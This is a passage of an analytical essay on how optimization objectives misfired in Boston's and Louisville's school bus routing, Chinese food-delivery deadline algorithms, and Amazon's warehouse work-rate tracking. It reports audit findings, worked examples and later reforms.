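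The timetable Boston announced in December 2017 would have changed the hours of about 85% of its schools. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would have dropped from 74% to 6%. In exchange, some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 and finished in the early afternoon, when many parents are at work. Parents protested that they would have to rearrange jobs and pay for childcare, and the district withdrew the plan before the end of the month. K-12 Dive reported that Bertsimas later said it was "hard to see the big picture" when a change hurts your own children.

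One reading is that the objective left out the disruption to people who had arranged their lives around the old start times. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018) shows that software can measure this disruption, at least roughly. It measures the harm to a school by how many minutes its start time moves, and compares several ways of limiting that harm. Suppose one timetable moves a single school by 120 minutes and another moves three schools by 45 minutes each. The first has the smaller total change, 120 minutes against 135, but the second has the smaller worst case, so the district would still have to choose between them.

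The other reading is that the objective was right and better-off parents rejected the result. Few families want the earliest or latest hours, but some schools must have them so that each bus can serve several schools. The old timetable gave better-off neighbourhoods more of the popular hours, so a fairer one had to take some of those hours from them.

The two readings imply conflicting remedies, because a penalty for changing school hours also protects whoever already has the best ones. Two years' notice of the new hours might have shown which reading was closer to the truth. Families would have had time to adapt, so any remaining opposition would have come mostly from people losing a good time slot. But parents with fixed shifts and little money for childcare also had reason to object, and they had not been the main beneficiaries of the old timetable.

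Boston kept the routing software. Its algorithm planned the whole system at once, and employees then adjusted the routes, partly because a 70-passenger bus can't easily make a U-turn, as Route Fifty (2019) explained. The publicity brought inquiries from dozens of policymakers. According to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, these inquiries led Dynamic Ideas, a company Bertsimas had started, to develop software for other districts. It later planned Louisville's buses under the name AlphaRoute.

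### Louisville's first day of school

Jefferson County Public Schools, which covers Louisville, has about 93,000 students. It ended the 2022–23 school year with 731 bus routes. A new plan that gave more families a choice of schools would need another 100 to 125 routes, but staff expected to have only about 550 drivers. AlphaRoute's solution used 567 buses, about a third fewer than the old system would have needed, compared with a 7% saving from Boston's software.

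These figures come from Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, an outside audit that the district commissioned. Much of the saving came from replacing two main start times with three, at 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40, so that most buses made three runs each morning instead of two. The plan also gave most buses different runs in the morning and the afternoon.

On August 9, 2023, 68% of the buses with usable GPS data reached school after the bell. The share of late buses rose during the morning, from 45% at schools that started at 7:40 to 74% at 8:40 and more than 80% at 9:40. Some of the recorded late arrivals may be errors, because the district had not set up the GPS boundaries around its schools properly. In the afternoon, 16% of buses came more than 45 minutes after dismissal. Some students got home at nearly 10pm, WDRB reported, and the district cancelled school for a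 week.

### Why minimizing buses removes slack

Slack is spare time in a timetable, and it stops a delay on one run from spreading to the next. If the timetable allows s spare minutes per run and run k takes dₖ minutes longer than planned, the bus finishes that run late by

Lₖ = max(0, Lₖ₋₁ + dₖ − s).

Suppose each run should take 45 minutes. The table compares a timetable that allows a bus 60 minutes per run with one that allows exactly 45.

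| Run | Delay on the run | Minutes late with 15 spare | Minutes late with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 26 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 35 |
| 4 | 5 | (another bus) | 40 |

In a three-hour morning, the first bus completes three runs and the second completes four. A district with 1,500 runs would therefore need 500 buses with slack but only 375 without it. Software that minimizes buses will choose 375 if it assumes that every run takes exactly 45 minutes, because under that assumption both plans get every student to school on time. The objective counts the extra buses that slack requires but not the lateness it prevents, and the forecast never predicts that lateness.

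A district can require a minimum gap between runs as a constraint, or it can put a price on lateness. Boston saved about $100,000 a year for each bus it removed, or $556 per school day in a 180-day year. If one more bus spared 200 students a 10-minute delay every day, the district would pay about 28 cents per student for each minute of delay avoided. Some districts might think that too expensive, but they would have weighed the price of the bus against the delay.

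Louisville was short of drivers, so it could not simply pay for more slack in its bus schedules. *Rural School Bus Routing and Scheduling* (2025) uses an objective better suited to this situation, minimizing students' total travel time with a fixed number of buses. The software would still need realistic delays in its forecasts, or it would count ten spare minutes as unnecessary travel time.

### What went wrong in Louisville

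AlphaRoute's stated objective differed from the district's request. The district asked the company to "increase overall efficiency in order to improve student experience", and mentioned later starts for older students, less crowded buses and shorter rides. In its notes, AlphaRoute listed the goals as reducing the number of buses and moving certain schools to earlier or later hours. It left out crowding and ride length, although it did set limits on both.

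AlphaRoute's notes also contain tighter timing assumptions than the district had supplied.

| Assumption | District's answer | AlphaRoute's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each student | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the first bell | 15–20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |

For a run with 12 stops and 40 students, about average for Louisville, the new figures allow 9 minutes and 20 seconds for stopping and boarding, half as much as the district's. If the district's figures were right, a bus would fall 28 minutes behind over three runs, even without traffic delays. However, the district had put question marks beside its first three answers, so they may have been guesses. AlphaRoute told WHAS11 that it had made the changes at the district's direction. Arriving five minutes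 before the bell also left no time for cafeteria breakfasts, which some students depend on.

Some of the lateness was built into the schedule. In about a quarter of cases, the morning schedule had one bus serve two or more schools with the same start time. A bus can drop students early at the first school, but in the afternoon it can't collect students from two schools at once. The software could produce such schedules because the district had allowed buses to come up to 40 minutes after dismissal. Some district staff said they had meant that allowance only for exceptional cases.

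The plan left many seats empty but little slack in the schedule. The district did not regularly count how many students rode its buses, and one leader told the auditors that it relied on a "gut feeling". It gave AlphaRoute a list of all eligible students, about 62,700, but in December 2023 drivers counted only about 51,000 on morning buses. Prismatic Services compared Louisville with Anne Arundel County in Maryland, which has slightly more eligible students and a larger area but uses only 519 buses. Anne Arundel studied who actually rode and assigned extra students to fill seats that would otherwise have been empty. The comparison suggests that Louisville's target number of buses was not absurd in itself.

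Other data were missing. The routes mostly left out two schools and had no stops for about 1,500 students whom the district had allowed to stay at their old schools. AlphaRoute blamed much of the disruption on roughly 5,000 stops that the district added afterwards, because travel times on some routes no longer matched the stops. The auditors' estimates of the stops needed to correct the plan's errors and omissions add up to 5,018. The close match calls for some caution, since neither the company nor the district could say exactly why each stop was added. Both explanations could be partly right, because a necessary stop still makes a bus late if nobody updates the timetable.

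The late delivery of the routes made all of these problems harder to fix. The district normally finished routing by early or mid-July. AlphaRoute delivered what the audit calls the final routes on July 17, though an AlphaRoute representative said they were meant to be only about 80% complete. The district had largely excluded its transportation department from the planning, and the department's coordinators then worked 35 days in a row on corrections. Drivers received route sheets of more than 30 pages instead of about 12. Several days before school opened, leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. When one school said its buses would come over an hour after dismissal, the central office replied, in effect, "let's see what happens on the first day of school".

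The hurried rollout probably explains much of the chaos on August 9, but problems of that kind should fade as drivers learn their routes and coordinators add missing stops. In January 2024, auditors still saw at least one late bus at 10 of the 12 schools they visited in the morning. This suggests that tight timing was a lasting problem, though a driver shortage would also cause delays. Buses had been unreliable before the rollout, too. In the auditors' survey, 77% of principals said that some buses had typically missed dismissal in 2022–23, compared with 95% in December 2023.

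The district ran fewer buses, but they drove 45% more miles in December 2023 than a year earlier. The auditors attribute the increase mainly to the different morning and afternoon runs and to the reduced use of depots, where students from one neighbourhood had changed to buses for different schools.

No objective could have produced more drivers, but more realistic timing assumptions would probably have shown that the district couldn't provide everything it had promised with about 550 of them. The school board could then have postponed the new choice plan or cut bus service in advance. Instead, the tight assumptions made the plan look feasible, and staff never gave the board their estimates of how many routes the plan needed and how many drivers they expected to have.

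AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, a former chief operating officer of Boston's schools, said some of the findings were untrue, Louisville Public Media (2024) reported. The company also accused Prismatic Services of a conflict of interest because Prismatic, too, advises districts on bus routing. The auditors stood by their findings, according to Louisville Public Media. The district's managers objected to how the lead auditor had presented the recommendations but agreed with nearly all of them.

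### Bus service after 2023

Six days after the failure, Louisville's school district ordered new routing software from Education Logistics (Edulog) for $242,000. It had abandoned an earlier Edulog system in the 1990s after spending about $1.5 million. Software could not solve the driver shortage, and in the spring of 2024 the board voted to stop busing most students at magnet schools, which draw students from across the district. This left more room in the remaining routes but burdened families who could not drive their children to school. Prismatic Services had warned that denying buses to magnet students would be inequitable.

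By August 2026 the reported problems were much smaller. A new bus-tracking app confused some parents on the first day of school (Essex, *JCPS parents face first-day frustrations with new bus tracking app*). Later that month the district blamed a mapping error for moving a sixth grader's stop to a road her family considered unsafe. It moved the stop back to the family's driveway less than 24 hours after WDRB first reported the complaint (Schanie, *JCPS blames mapping error for moving 6th grader's bus stop*).

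## Delivery time targets for food couriers in China

Food delivery software in China estimates delivery times from couriers' past times, but some couriers achieved those times by speeding and running red lights. This is almost the opposite of the problem in Louisville, where buses ran late partly because the timetable assumed faster stops than drivers could manage.

Meituan and Ele.me were China's two dominant food delivery platforms when their delivery deadlines came to public attention in 2020. A customer orders a meal in an app, and a courier, usually on an electric bike, must deliver it by a deadline that the platform's software calculates. For years, couriers who missed the deadline lost pay.

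### How Meituan assigns orders

*Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World's Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Meituan introduced in 2019. Every 30 seconds, the system matches each city's new orders with couriers. For each possible match, it predicts the sequence of stops the courier would make, how late the order would arrive and how much further the courier would travel. It then looks for the set of matches with the best weighted sum of lateness and added distance.

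For example, suppose each minute of lateness adds 1 penalty point, each extra kilometre adds 2, and the order goes to the courier with the fewest points. A nearby courier who would arrive 3 minutes late after an extra 0.4 km has 3.8 points. A courier further away who would arrive on time after an extra 1.5 km has 3 points and gets the order. If each minute of lateness added only half a point, the nearby courier would get the order with 2.3 points.

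Meituan adjusts the weights automatically. For each goal, such as punctuality, it sets an "ideal point", which is the average of past results for that city and time of day plus an offset that managers can tune. The weight η then changes by the rule

ηₜ₊₁ = γ·max(0, U − fₜ) + (1 − γ)·ηₜ,

where U is the ideal point, fₜ is the current result and γ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the weight responds. When too few orders arrive on time, lateness counts for more in later rounds. This method can also raise the standard over time. If 95% of lunch orders have usually arrived on time and the offset is one percentage point, the software aims for 96%. Once 96% is usual, the same offset makes the goal 97%.

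The constraints are that each order goes to one courier, who must collect it before delivering it and can carry only so much. Liang and colleagues write that couriers want a "safe and stable environment", but they name no score or constraint for safety. An on-time delivery therefore scores the same whether the courier ran two red lights or had empty roads.

Between 2019 and 2022, the average delivery time fell by 20.96%, and the distance couriers travelled per order fell from about 2 km to 1.5 km. Full-time couriers delivered more than twice as many orders a day, and Meituan saved about $230 million a year in payments to couriers. The software probably did not cause all of these changes, because daily orders in peak season also doubled, and combining trips is easier when more people order from the same streets. When Meituan tested two of the system's components separately, each reduced distance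 by only about 1% and raised the share of punctual orders by about 0.3 percentage points.

### How the platforms predict delivery times

The deadline comes from a separate forecast. Meituan Technology Team's *Deep Learning-Based ETA Estimation in Meituan's Delivery System* describes a model trained on past orders. The training penalty is 1.8 for each minute an order arrives after the estimate and 1.2 for each minute it arrives before. With those penalties alone, the best estimate is the time by which 1.8/(1.2 + 1.8), or 60%, of deliveries arrive. Meituan then adds time based on the distance, the price and how uncertain the forecast is.

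Ele.me, which belongs to Alibaba, built a similar model. According to Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How AI Predicts Food Delivery Times*, one of the model's inputs is a weighted average of the real delivery times of similar past orders. If three such orders took 30, 32 and 34 minutes, their simple average is 32 minutes. If couriers hurry and deliver each of the next three orders two minutes faster, the average for those three drops to 30.

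The Ele.me model reduced the average forecasting error by 9.8% and customer complaints by 19.3%. But deadlines based on accurate forecasts of how fast couriers ride are safe only if the couriers are riding safely.

### The Renwu investigation

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu published Lai Youxuan's *外卖骑手，困在系统里* ("Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System"), based on almost six months of reporting and interviews with about 30 couriers. The couriers and a former station manager said that delivery time limits had shrunk.

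| Who reported it | Trip | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Former Meituan station manager | 3 km | 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017, 38 in 2018 |
| Ele.me courier in Beijing | 2 km | 32 minutes, then 30 from October 2019 |
| Meituan courier in Chongqing | Long-distance orders | 50 minutes, then 35 at about the same time |

Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had studied couriers since 2017, told the magazine that couriers' efforts to meet the time limits could make the limits shorter. Couriers hurry to avoid penalties, and the platform's software uses data from their faster deliveries to set shorter targets, so they must hurry more. A warehouse target based on co-workers' output can rise in much the same way.

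If couriers beat each target by 5% and their delivery time becomes the next target, a 60-minute target falls to about 38 minutes after nine rounds (60 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 37.8). The target stops falling if couriers only just meet it.

The target also stops falling when couriers can go no faster, but by then it may be dangerously short. In a hypothetical example, a trip takes at least 45 minutes within the law and 38 with speeding and running red lights. For five rounds, couriers can beat the target lawfully. From the sixth, they have to break the law, and the target eventually settles at 38 minutes. Anyone who obeys the law is then at least seven minutes late. Enough slow, lawful deliveries would push the estimate back up, but couriers who are often late lose money and may quit, so more of the data comes from faster couriers.

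### How much of the loop is documented

The platforms' engineers have described how the forecasts use past delivery times. Couriers told Renwu about the penalties and admitted breaking traffic laws to avoid them. Nobody has documented that faster riding caused any particular cut in the targets. Sun studied the platforms from outside, and their engineers would not discuss the system with Renwu, with one at Meituan calling it a company secret.

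The former station manager's figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that managers decided to shorten the delivery times. He remembered three notices from Meituan telling stations to speed up. Cuts of 25% and 16%, about a year apart, look more like managers' decisions than a model gradually adjusting to new data. The managers may have looked at the same data and concluded that couriers could go faster.

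Better dispatching can also shorten deliveries without couriers speeding more. Meituan saved half a kilometre per order, which takes a minute and a half to ride at 20 km/h, and waits at restaurants fell by 16%. But if the average delivery had originally taken 30 minutes, a 21% cut would be more than six minutes, and Meituan's figures do not show how much of that came from faster riding.

Some deadlines may have been too short because of mapping and routing errors. One courier complained to Sun that the app showed a trip as 5 km when it was really 7 km, which adds six minutes at 20 km/h. Another, in Guizhou, showed Renwu a Meituan route that went almost 2 km against traffic. A video blogger who tried the job in Beijing found that the app gave her walking directions, which ignore one-way streets, and based her deadline on them. Such errors would make couriers late or tempt them to break the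 law even if the platforms had never shortened their time targets.

### What the accident figures show

Police figures make clear that courier crashes were common, but they are a poor guide to the trend.

| Place and period | Couriers covered | Accidents | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, all of 2017 | Parcel and food | 117 | 9 | 134 |
| Shanghai, first half of 2019 | Parcel and food | 325 | 5 | 324 |
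| Nanjing, first half of 2017 | Food | 3,242 | 3 | 2,473 |

Lee (2019) reports the 2019 figures in *上半年上海快递、外卖行业交通事故325起 饿了么占34.2%* and attributes the surge to a boom in home delivery and couriers rushing to meet time limits. At an annual rate, accidents in Shanghai rose to more than five times their 2017 level, but deaths barely changed, from nine in 2017 to five in the first half of 2019. Minor collisions are much easier to overlook than deaths, so better recording could explain part of the apparent rise in accidents. Couriers also made more deliveries, and without the number of orders or kilometres ridden, the figures cannot show whether each trip became more dangerous.

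The Shanghai police figures for 2017 are inconsistent. SHINE's *Food firms 'need to act' over traffic offenses by couriers* reports that 76 food couriers died or were injured in the first half of the year. But SHINE's *9 killed, 134 injured in accidents involving deliverymen last year* counts only 57 dead or injured couriers for the full year, although it also covers parcel couriers. The two counts must have used different definitions.

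Differences between cities are larger still. China Daily's *Chinese police warn of food delivery-related road accidents* (2017) lists 3,242 accidents in Nanjing and 76 in Shanghai, a much bigger city. The actual number of courier accidents in Nanjing was surely not 43 times Shanghai's.

In the full-year count for Shanghai, 82 of the 134 injured people and four of the nine dead were cyclists, pedestrians or others who were not couriers. Much of the harm from hurried deliveries therefore fell on people who were neither earning money from them nor waiting for a meal.

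Police in Chengdu recorded nearly 10,000 traffic violations by food couriers in seven months of 2018, Lai reports, along with 196 accidents that killed or injured 155 people. The number of recorded violations depends partly on how hard the police look for them. In most of Shanghai's fatal cases in early 2017, couriers had hit motor vehicles while breaking traffic law, which fits Sun's view that time pressure was the main cause of the accidents. But couriers might break traffic law even with generous deadlines, and those who obey the law still have accidents. One courier who told Renwu that he never ran a red light or rode against traffic broke an ankle when a car hit him, and the police held the driver entirely responsible.

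A better test would compare couriers with tight deadlines to couriers with generous ones on similar streets, and count crashes per kilometre. Meituan already compares versions of its software in controlled tests lasting at least two weeks. The results Liang and colleagues report from these tests include punctuality and distance, but not crashes. Crashes may be too rare to measure in two weeks, but location data from couriers' phones could reveal speeding or riding against traffic.

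### Other reasons to hurry

Couriers earn more by riding faster even when no deadline is close, because the platforms pay them per order. At 5 yuan (about 70 US cents) an order, a courier who takes 20 minutes per order makes 15 yuan an hour. One Shanghai courier told Renwu that riding against traffic saved five minutes per order. That would raise earnings to 20 yuan an hour.

Pay rules added to the pressure on couriers. Ele.me paid couriers 5 yuan per order if they completed up to 500 orders in a month, and 6 yuan if they completed 800 to 1,000. In one city, a part-time Meituan courier had to deliver 200 orders in a week, 97% of them on time, to get a 220-yuan bonus. Part-timers lost half the fee for any order they delivered even a second late.

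Restaurants often used up the time the deadline allowed. One courier waited 40 minutes at a restaurant that had not started cooking the soup when he arrived. A courier interviewed for *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) said that couriers could report a slow restaurant twice per order and get six extra minutes each time. The extension applied only to that order, so a courier who was carrying three orders and waited an unexpected 15 minutes for one of them would get 12 extra minutes on that order and none on the other two.

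Station managers could make matters worse by giving couriers more orders than the software would assign. At the former manager's station, Meituan's software stopped sending orders to a courier who already had 12, but managers could move any number of orders between couriers by hand, and one courier ended up with 26. Stations had their own targets, usually no more than 3% of orders late, and those in the bottom 10% of their area each year risked losing their contracts.

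Rivalry between the platforms drove all this. Restaurants pressed for faster couriers, and customers got used to short waits. One customer in Shanghai, whose salads used to take about 45 minutes to arrive, called the courier five times when a delivery took more than 30. In 2017 Nanjing's police blamed the delivery companies' business models for the rise in accidents and asked them to ease the pressure, according to Sixth Tone's *Nanjing Police Curb Food Couriers' Risky Driving*. A platform that gave its couriers more time might have lost customers to the other. The two delivery firms in the first section, which each kept speeding up, faced the same problem.

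### Changes from 2020 to 2022

Both platforms reacted to the Renwu article almost immediately. Ele.me let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, which critics saw as shifting its responsibility onto customers. Meituan announced eight minutes of flexibility for couriers and longer deadlines in bad weather, according to the website Chuang (2020), which published an English translation of the article. Extra minutes help only if the target stops shrinking, because a 45-minute limit that kept falling by 5% a round would lose more than eight minutes in four rounds.

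On July 26, 2021, seven government agencies issued guidelines that urged platforms to relax deadlines and guarantee couriers insurance and at least the minimum wage. National rules on algorithms that took effect in March 2022 required companies to protect workers' rights when using software to assign orders and set pay and working hours.

In September 2021 Meituan explained how it set delivery times. Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) reports that the company calculates four estimates and uses the longest. One comes from a machine learning model, and the other three are "protection times" based respectively on the city's conditions, the usual length of each step in a delivery, and distance. If the model gives 34 minutes and the others give 36, 39 and 35, the courier gets 39.

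Using the longest estimate can stop the loop only if at least one estimate doesn't depend on how fast couriers have been riding. The estimate based on the usual length of each step does depend on it, so speeding could shorten that estimate along with the model's. The estimate based on distance is a reliable minimum if it assumes a speed couriers can lawfully keep up. Meituan was describing its existing method, so couriers may already have had these protections when they complained to Renwu. Caixin noted that the further changes Meituan promised, such as more time when restaurants were slow, might not fix routes that sent couriers against traffic.

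Police in Shanghai and Nanjing had warned delivery companies in 2017, but fines for lateness continued for years afterwards. Meituan could also relax its demands. When couriers were scarce during the COVID-19 pandemic, it changed the dispatch system's objective from delivering orders on time to completing them, and tolerated late deliveries, as Liang and colleagues describe. This suggests that the company accepted much of the danger in exchange for fast service, although it surely did not want its couriers to crash. The danger fell mostly on other people. The tightening loop, if it operated, was a fault in the forecast, but the platforms chose to punish lateness.

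### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Ele.me, since renamed Taobao Instant Commerce, signed an agreement with representatives of Shanghai's couriers that covered pay, order assignment, delivery times and routes. Li (2025), in *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers*, calls it the first of its kind in China. The platform then began replacing fines for late orders with a score that rises when couriers deliver on time and falls when they deliver late. By December 2025, Meituan was testing a similar policy in more than 70 cities, and JD.com, a newer rival in food delivery, had announced a test in 25.

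*Delivery platform reforms prioritize riders' safety over speed* (Ji, 2026) reports that the platforms removed penalties for late deliveries in early 2026. That may overstate the change, because in August Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) still described couriers as facing a penalty for missing a deadline. Both accounts could be right if one counts only fines and the other also counts lost points, which can matter as much as fines if they decide who gets the best orders or bonuses.

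On August 13, 2026, Meituan, JD.com and Taobao's delivery service agreed to further measures after talks with couriers, academics and lawmakers, according to MLex's *China food-delivery giants ease algorithmic strain on riders amid regulatory push* (2026). The advantage of a joint agreement is that no platform has to slow down while its rivals stay fast.

The main change is a timer that pauses at red lights. Meituan used to estimate how long couriers would spend at lights. In the pilot areas, it now combines live traffic light data with the courier's position and route, and extends the deadline by the time the courier waits. A courier who stops at five lights for 40 seconds each gets another 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Running those lights no longer helps the courier meet the deadline, but it still saves time that the courier can use for another paid order.

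The platforms also agreed to assume an average speed of no more than 15 km/h in the arrival times they show customers. At that speed, 3 km takes 12 minutes, compared with just over 7 at 25 km/h, the legal limit for electric bikes. Using the same cap to set couriers' deadlines would keep the estimated riding time from shrinking, however fast couriers went. The platforms could also break the feedback loop by excluding from the training data any trip faster than a lawful rider could manage.

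### Whether couriers are safer

The evidence so far comes mostly from the platforms and state media. Taobao Instant Commerce reported positive feedback from couriers and customers, which doesn't measure safety. Li, writing for a state-run Shanghai news service, reports that violations and accidents involving couriers declined after the new algorithm arrived, but gives no figures. The article in China Daily, a state newspaper, bases its claim of "significantly reduced" danger on one Meituan team leader's account. He has delivered food since 2014 and leads more than 110 couriers, so he is well placed to know how the work has changed, but he can't know how many accidents there were across the country. He said that couriers now carry at most six or seven orders at a time instead of 12.

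Even a real decline in violations in Shanghai would be hard to attribute to the algorithm, because the city introduced a safety code for couriers in the same month as the agreement with Ele.me. Under the code, police combine records of each courier's accidents and violations, and couriers with a red code may be suspended or blacklisted (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai initiates courier safety code to rein in traffic violations*, 2025). Police had blacklisted more than 400 couriers by July 2025. Fear of losing their jobs could have led couriers to commit fewer violations even under the old deadlines.

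The interviews by Renwu and in the 2022 study were more independent, but they took place before these reforms. The timers offer a better chance to measure the effect because they are reaching cities at different times. Suzhou started on July 31, 2026, parts of Beijing on August 13, and Wuxi and Qingdao on August 17. Meituan was considering more than 20 other cities and expected to cover over a million couriers by the end of the year. Comparing crashes per order in cities that got the timers early with those in similar cities that don't have them yet would separate the timers' effect from national trends, if the police counted crashes the same way throughout.

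## Work rates and injuries in Amazon warehouses

Amazon, like China's delivery platforms, uses software to track how fast people work and to identify those who are too slow. The main danger in its warehouses is repetition rather than traffic, because a worker may make the same movement thousands of times in a shift. Amazon had its own researchers study whether the pace of work caused injuries, and some of their findings have become public.

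Most of those findings appear in *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labor committee (HELP). The staff worked for the committee's chair, Senator Bernie Sanders. They interviewed 135 workers and received 285 documents from Amazon, only eight of which were about the internal studies. The workers had chosen to come forward and the staff openly criticized Amazon, so the internal documents are the strongest evidence in the report.

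### How Amazon measures speed

In a robotic warehouse, machines bring tall shelves to people at workstations. Stowers put goods on the shelves, pickers take out customers' orders, and packers box them. Scanners and workstation software give managers three measures of each worker's speed.

| Measure | What it records | Examples from workers and documents |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Items handled per hour | 350 to 450 for pickers, 600 for packers who seal small envelopes |
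| Takt time | Average seconds between scans | 13 seconds for one worker, 7 for another |
| Unknown idle time | Minutes of inactivity without an accepted reason | A written warning for 34 minutes |

At 600 envelopes an hour, a packer seals one every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. Takt time is an average over the whole shift, so a pause to stretch or deal with a jammed machine makes it worse. The warning in the table went to a worker in DuPont, Washington, who had 48 idle minutes one morning in December 2023 and said they had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused only 14 minutes, for walking there and back.

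Each week, Amazon compares each worker's speed with that of others doing the same job in the same building, and the slowest 5% may receive a write-up. Repeated write-ups lead to dismissal, although Amazon told the Senate HELP Committee that this rarely happens. The system covers only entry-level workers in certain jobs who have worked at least 160 hours.

Under a rule based on rank, some workers always count as too slow. In a team of 100, five people are in the slowest 5% even if the whole team works faster than last year, and a worker who speeds up enough to leave that group moves someone else into it. If weekly rankings were random, about 93% of workers would land in the bottom 5% at least once a year (1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93). In practice, the same slow workers probably appear there repeatedly.

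In 2020, however, workers received an automatic write-up only if they were also below half the expected rate. If the expected rate was 300, a picker with a rate of 160 would not receive one, even in last place. The Senate HELP Committee did not learn whether Amazon still applies this condition. If it does, some teams may go for weeks without a write-up.

Amazon denies having fixed quotas. It says its expectations reflect what each site's team is achieving, so it asks only for what "the vast majority" of workers show is possible. If workers speed up to meet such a target, their faster pace can raise the next one, and the couriers' deadlines may have tightened in the same way. Meeting the target also shows only that most people can keep up the pace for a week, and a back injury may take years to develop.

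### Speed and care as competing tasks

In a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time and attention, a stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others.

A simple version has a worker who puts effort s into speed and c into care, and chooses both to maximize

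b·s + v·c − ½s² − ½c² − k·s·c.

Here b is the benefit of working faster, such as a lower risk of a write-up, and v is the benefit of working carefully, such as less pain. The squared terms are the cost of effort. The last term makes care harder when the worker is hurrying, and k, between 0 and 1, sets how much harder. The best choices, as long as neither is negative, are

s = (b − k·v)/(1 − k²) and c = (v − k·b)/(1 − k²).

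The table shows what happens if v is 10 and k is 0.5.

| Pressure for speed (b) | Speed (s) | Care (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 6 |
| 14 | 12 | 4 |
| 17 | 16 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

The worker values safety as much in the last row as in the first, but takes no care. If k were zero, care would stay at 10 however hard the employer pushed. The dispute about Amazon is therefore largely about k, that is, whether working safely takes time workers need to keep up.

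Washington State regulators wrote that the pace at an Amazon delivery station in Sumner left too little time for "proper lifting form" or for accepting help with loading vans, according to The Columbian's *Amazon forced drivers to work at dangerously fast pace WA regulator says*. Amazon disagreed and appealed. One warehouse worker similarly told Senate staff that nobody could lift the way Amazon's training videos showed and still meet the required work rate.

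An employer can respond by measuring care as well as speed, redesigning the job so that care takes less time, or rewarding speed less. Amazon briefly rewarded speed less in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Project Soteria

In March 2020 Amazon stopped monitoring work rates, paused write-ups for slow work and gave workers unlimited unpaid time off until May. Injuries in its warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level. Amazon set up Project Soteria to find out why injuries had fallen and how to keep them low.

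The team analysed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 workers and tested 42 variables, including staffing, customer demand, the weight people lifted and their earlier injuries. Demand, work rate and total weight lifted were most strongly linked to injuries. The team also concluded that the pause in write-ups had helped. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed, which the researchers attributed to stress and fear of dismissal.

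The doubling could also arise because injuries lead to write-ups. A worker whose shoulder already hurts may slow down, get a write-up and report the injury a week later. The drop in 2020 is also hard to interpret because the pandemic changed demand, staffing and time off at about the same time as discipline changed.

The team also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%, and that cutting unpaid time off from 40 hours to 26 would increase injury reports by 25%. Rest probably prevents some injuries, but sore workers who have time off left may also go home without reporting an injury.

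The researchers proposed keeping the pause in discipline while they studied it further, and testing more flexible time off at some sites. Senior managers refused. According to the team's August 2020 report, the managers wanted proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity and the ability to deliver on time". The team then suggested writing up the slowest 3% of workers instead of 5%. Amazon did so when it resumed discipline that October, but later went back to 5%.

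The August report also set out a new calculation, which in symbols is

maximize r subject to p(r, x) ≤ p̄,

where r is the number of items per hour, p is the daily chance of injury, x stands for other policies and p̄ is the highest acceptable chance. For pickers in robotic warehouses, the answer was 341 items an hour, compared with 282 at the time. Reaching it without more injuries would have required seven other changes, including full staffing, more than 600% more unpaid time off and many more write-ups. The write-ups are a strange ingredient, because the same report linked them to injuries. The Senate HELP Committee saw no sign that Amazon adopted the plan.

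This calculation treats injuries as a constraint, and a limit set at the current level cannot make the work safer. If a better workstation reduced the risk of each pick, the software would raise the rate until the chance of injury was back at the limit. The same method could reduce injuries if managers lowered the limit, p̄, every year.

In the spring of 2021, Soteria researchers tested another way to reduce injuries at one Washington warehouse, moving pickers to a different job for at least a quarter of each shift. Musculoskeletal disorders (MSDs), such as strains, sprains and damaged discs, fell by half. The pick rate initially dropped from 300 to 260 items an hour but ended above 300. A three-month trial at one site proves little, but the result was good enough to deserve a larger test. Amazon considered eight more sites for 2022. It has since said publicly that it rotates jobs in some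 form, but it gave the Senate staff no evidence that this came from the trial.

### Project Elderwand

In about 2021 another Amazon team studied how often a picker in a robotic warehouse could repeat the same movement before the strain on the lower back became too great. The team put the upper limit at 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift. The average picker handled 2,398, and at some sites the figure passed 3,000.

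| Pace | Items per hour | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| Elderwand's upper limit | 216 | 16.7 |
| Average picker | 266 | 13.5 |
| Soteria's calculated maximum | 341 | 10.6 |
| Rate several pickers reported | 350 | 10.3 |

The team estimated that keeping to the limit of 1,940 items would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. The average picker's workload would fall by the same percentage, from 2,398 items to 1,940, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to the number of items. But the team also reported that every 100 extra items raise injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, which would make the reduction only about 3% to 4%. The two estimates may cover different kinds of injury, but the documents don't provide enough support for the larger one. The limit could also have been stricter, because 1,940 was the top of a range that began at 1,690.

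To enforce the limit, the team proposed adapting software that already suggested a 30-second break every hour. The new version would stop assigning items to anyone working too fast. Amazon approved a small preliminary trial, but designed it to test whether the breaks disrupted operations. The team said the trial would be too small to show an effect on musculoskeletal disorders.

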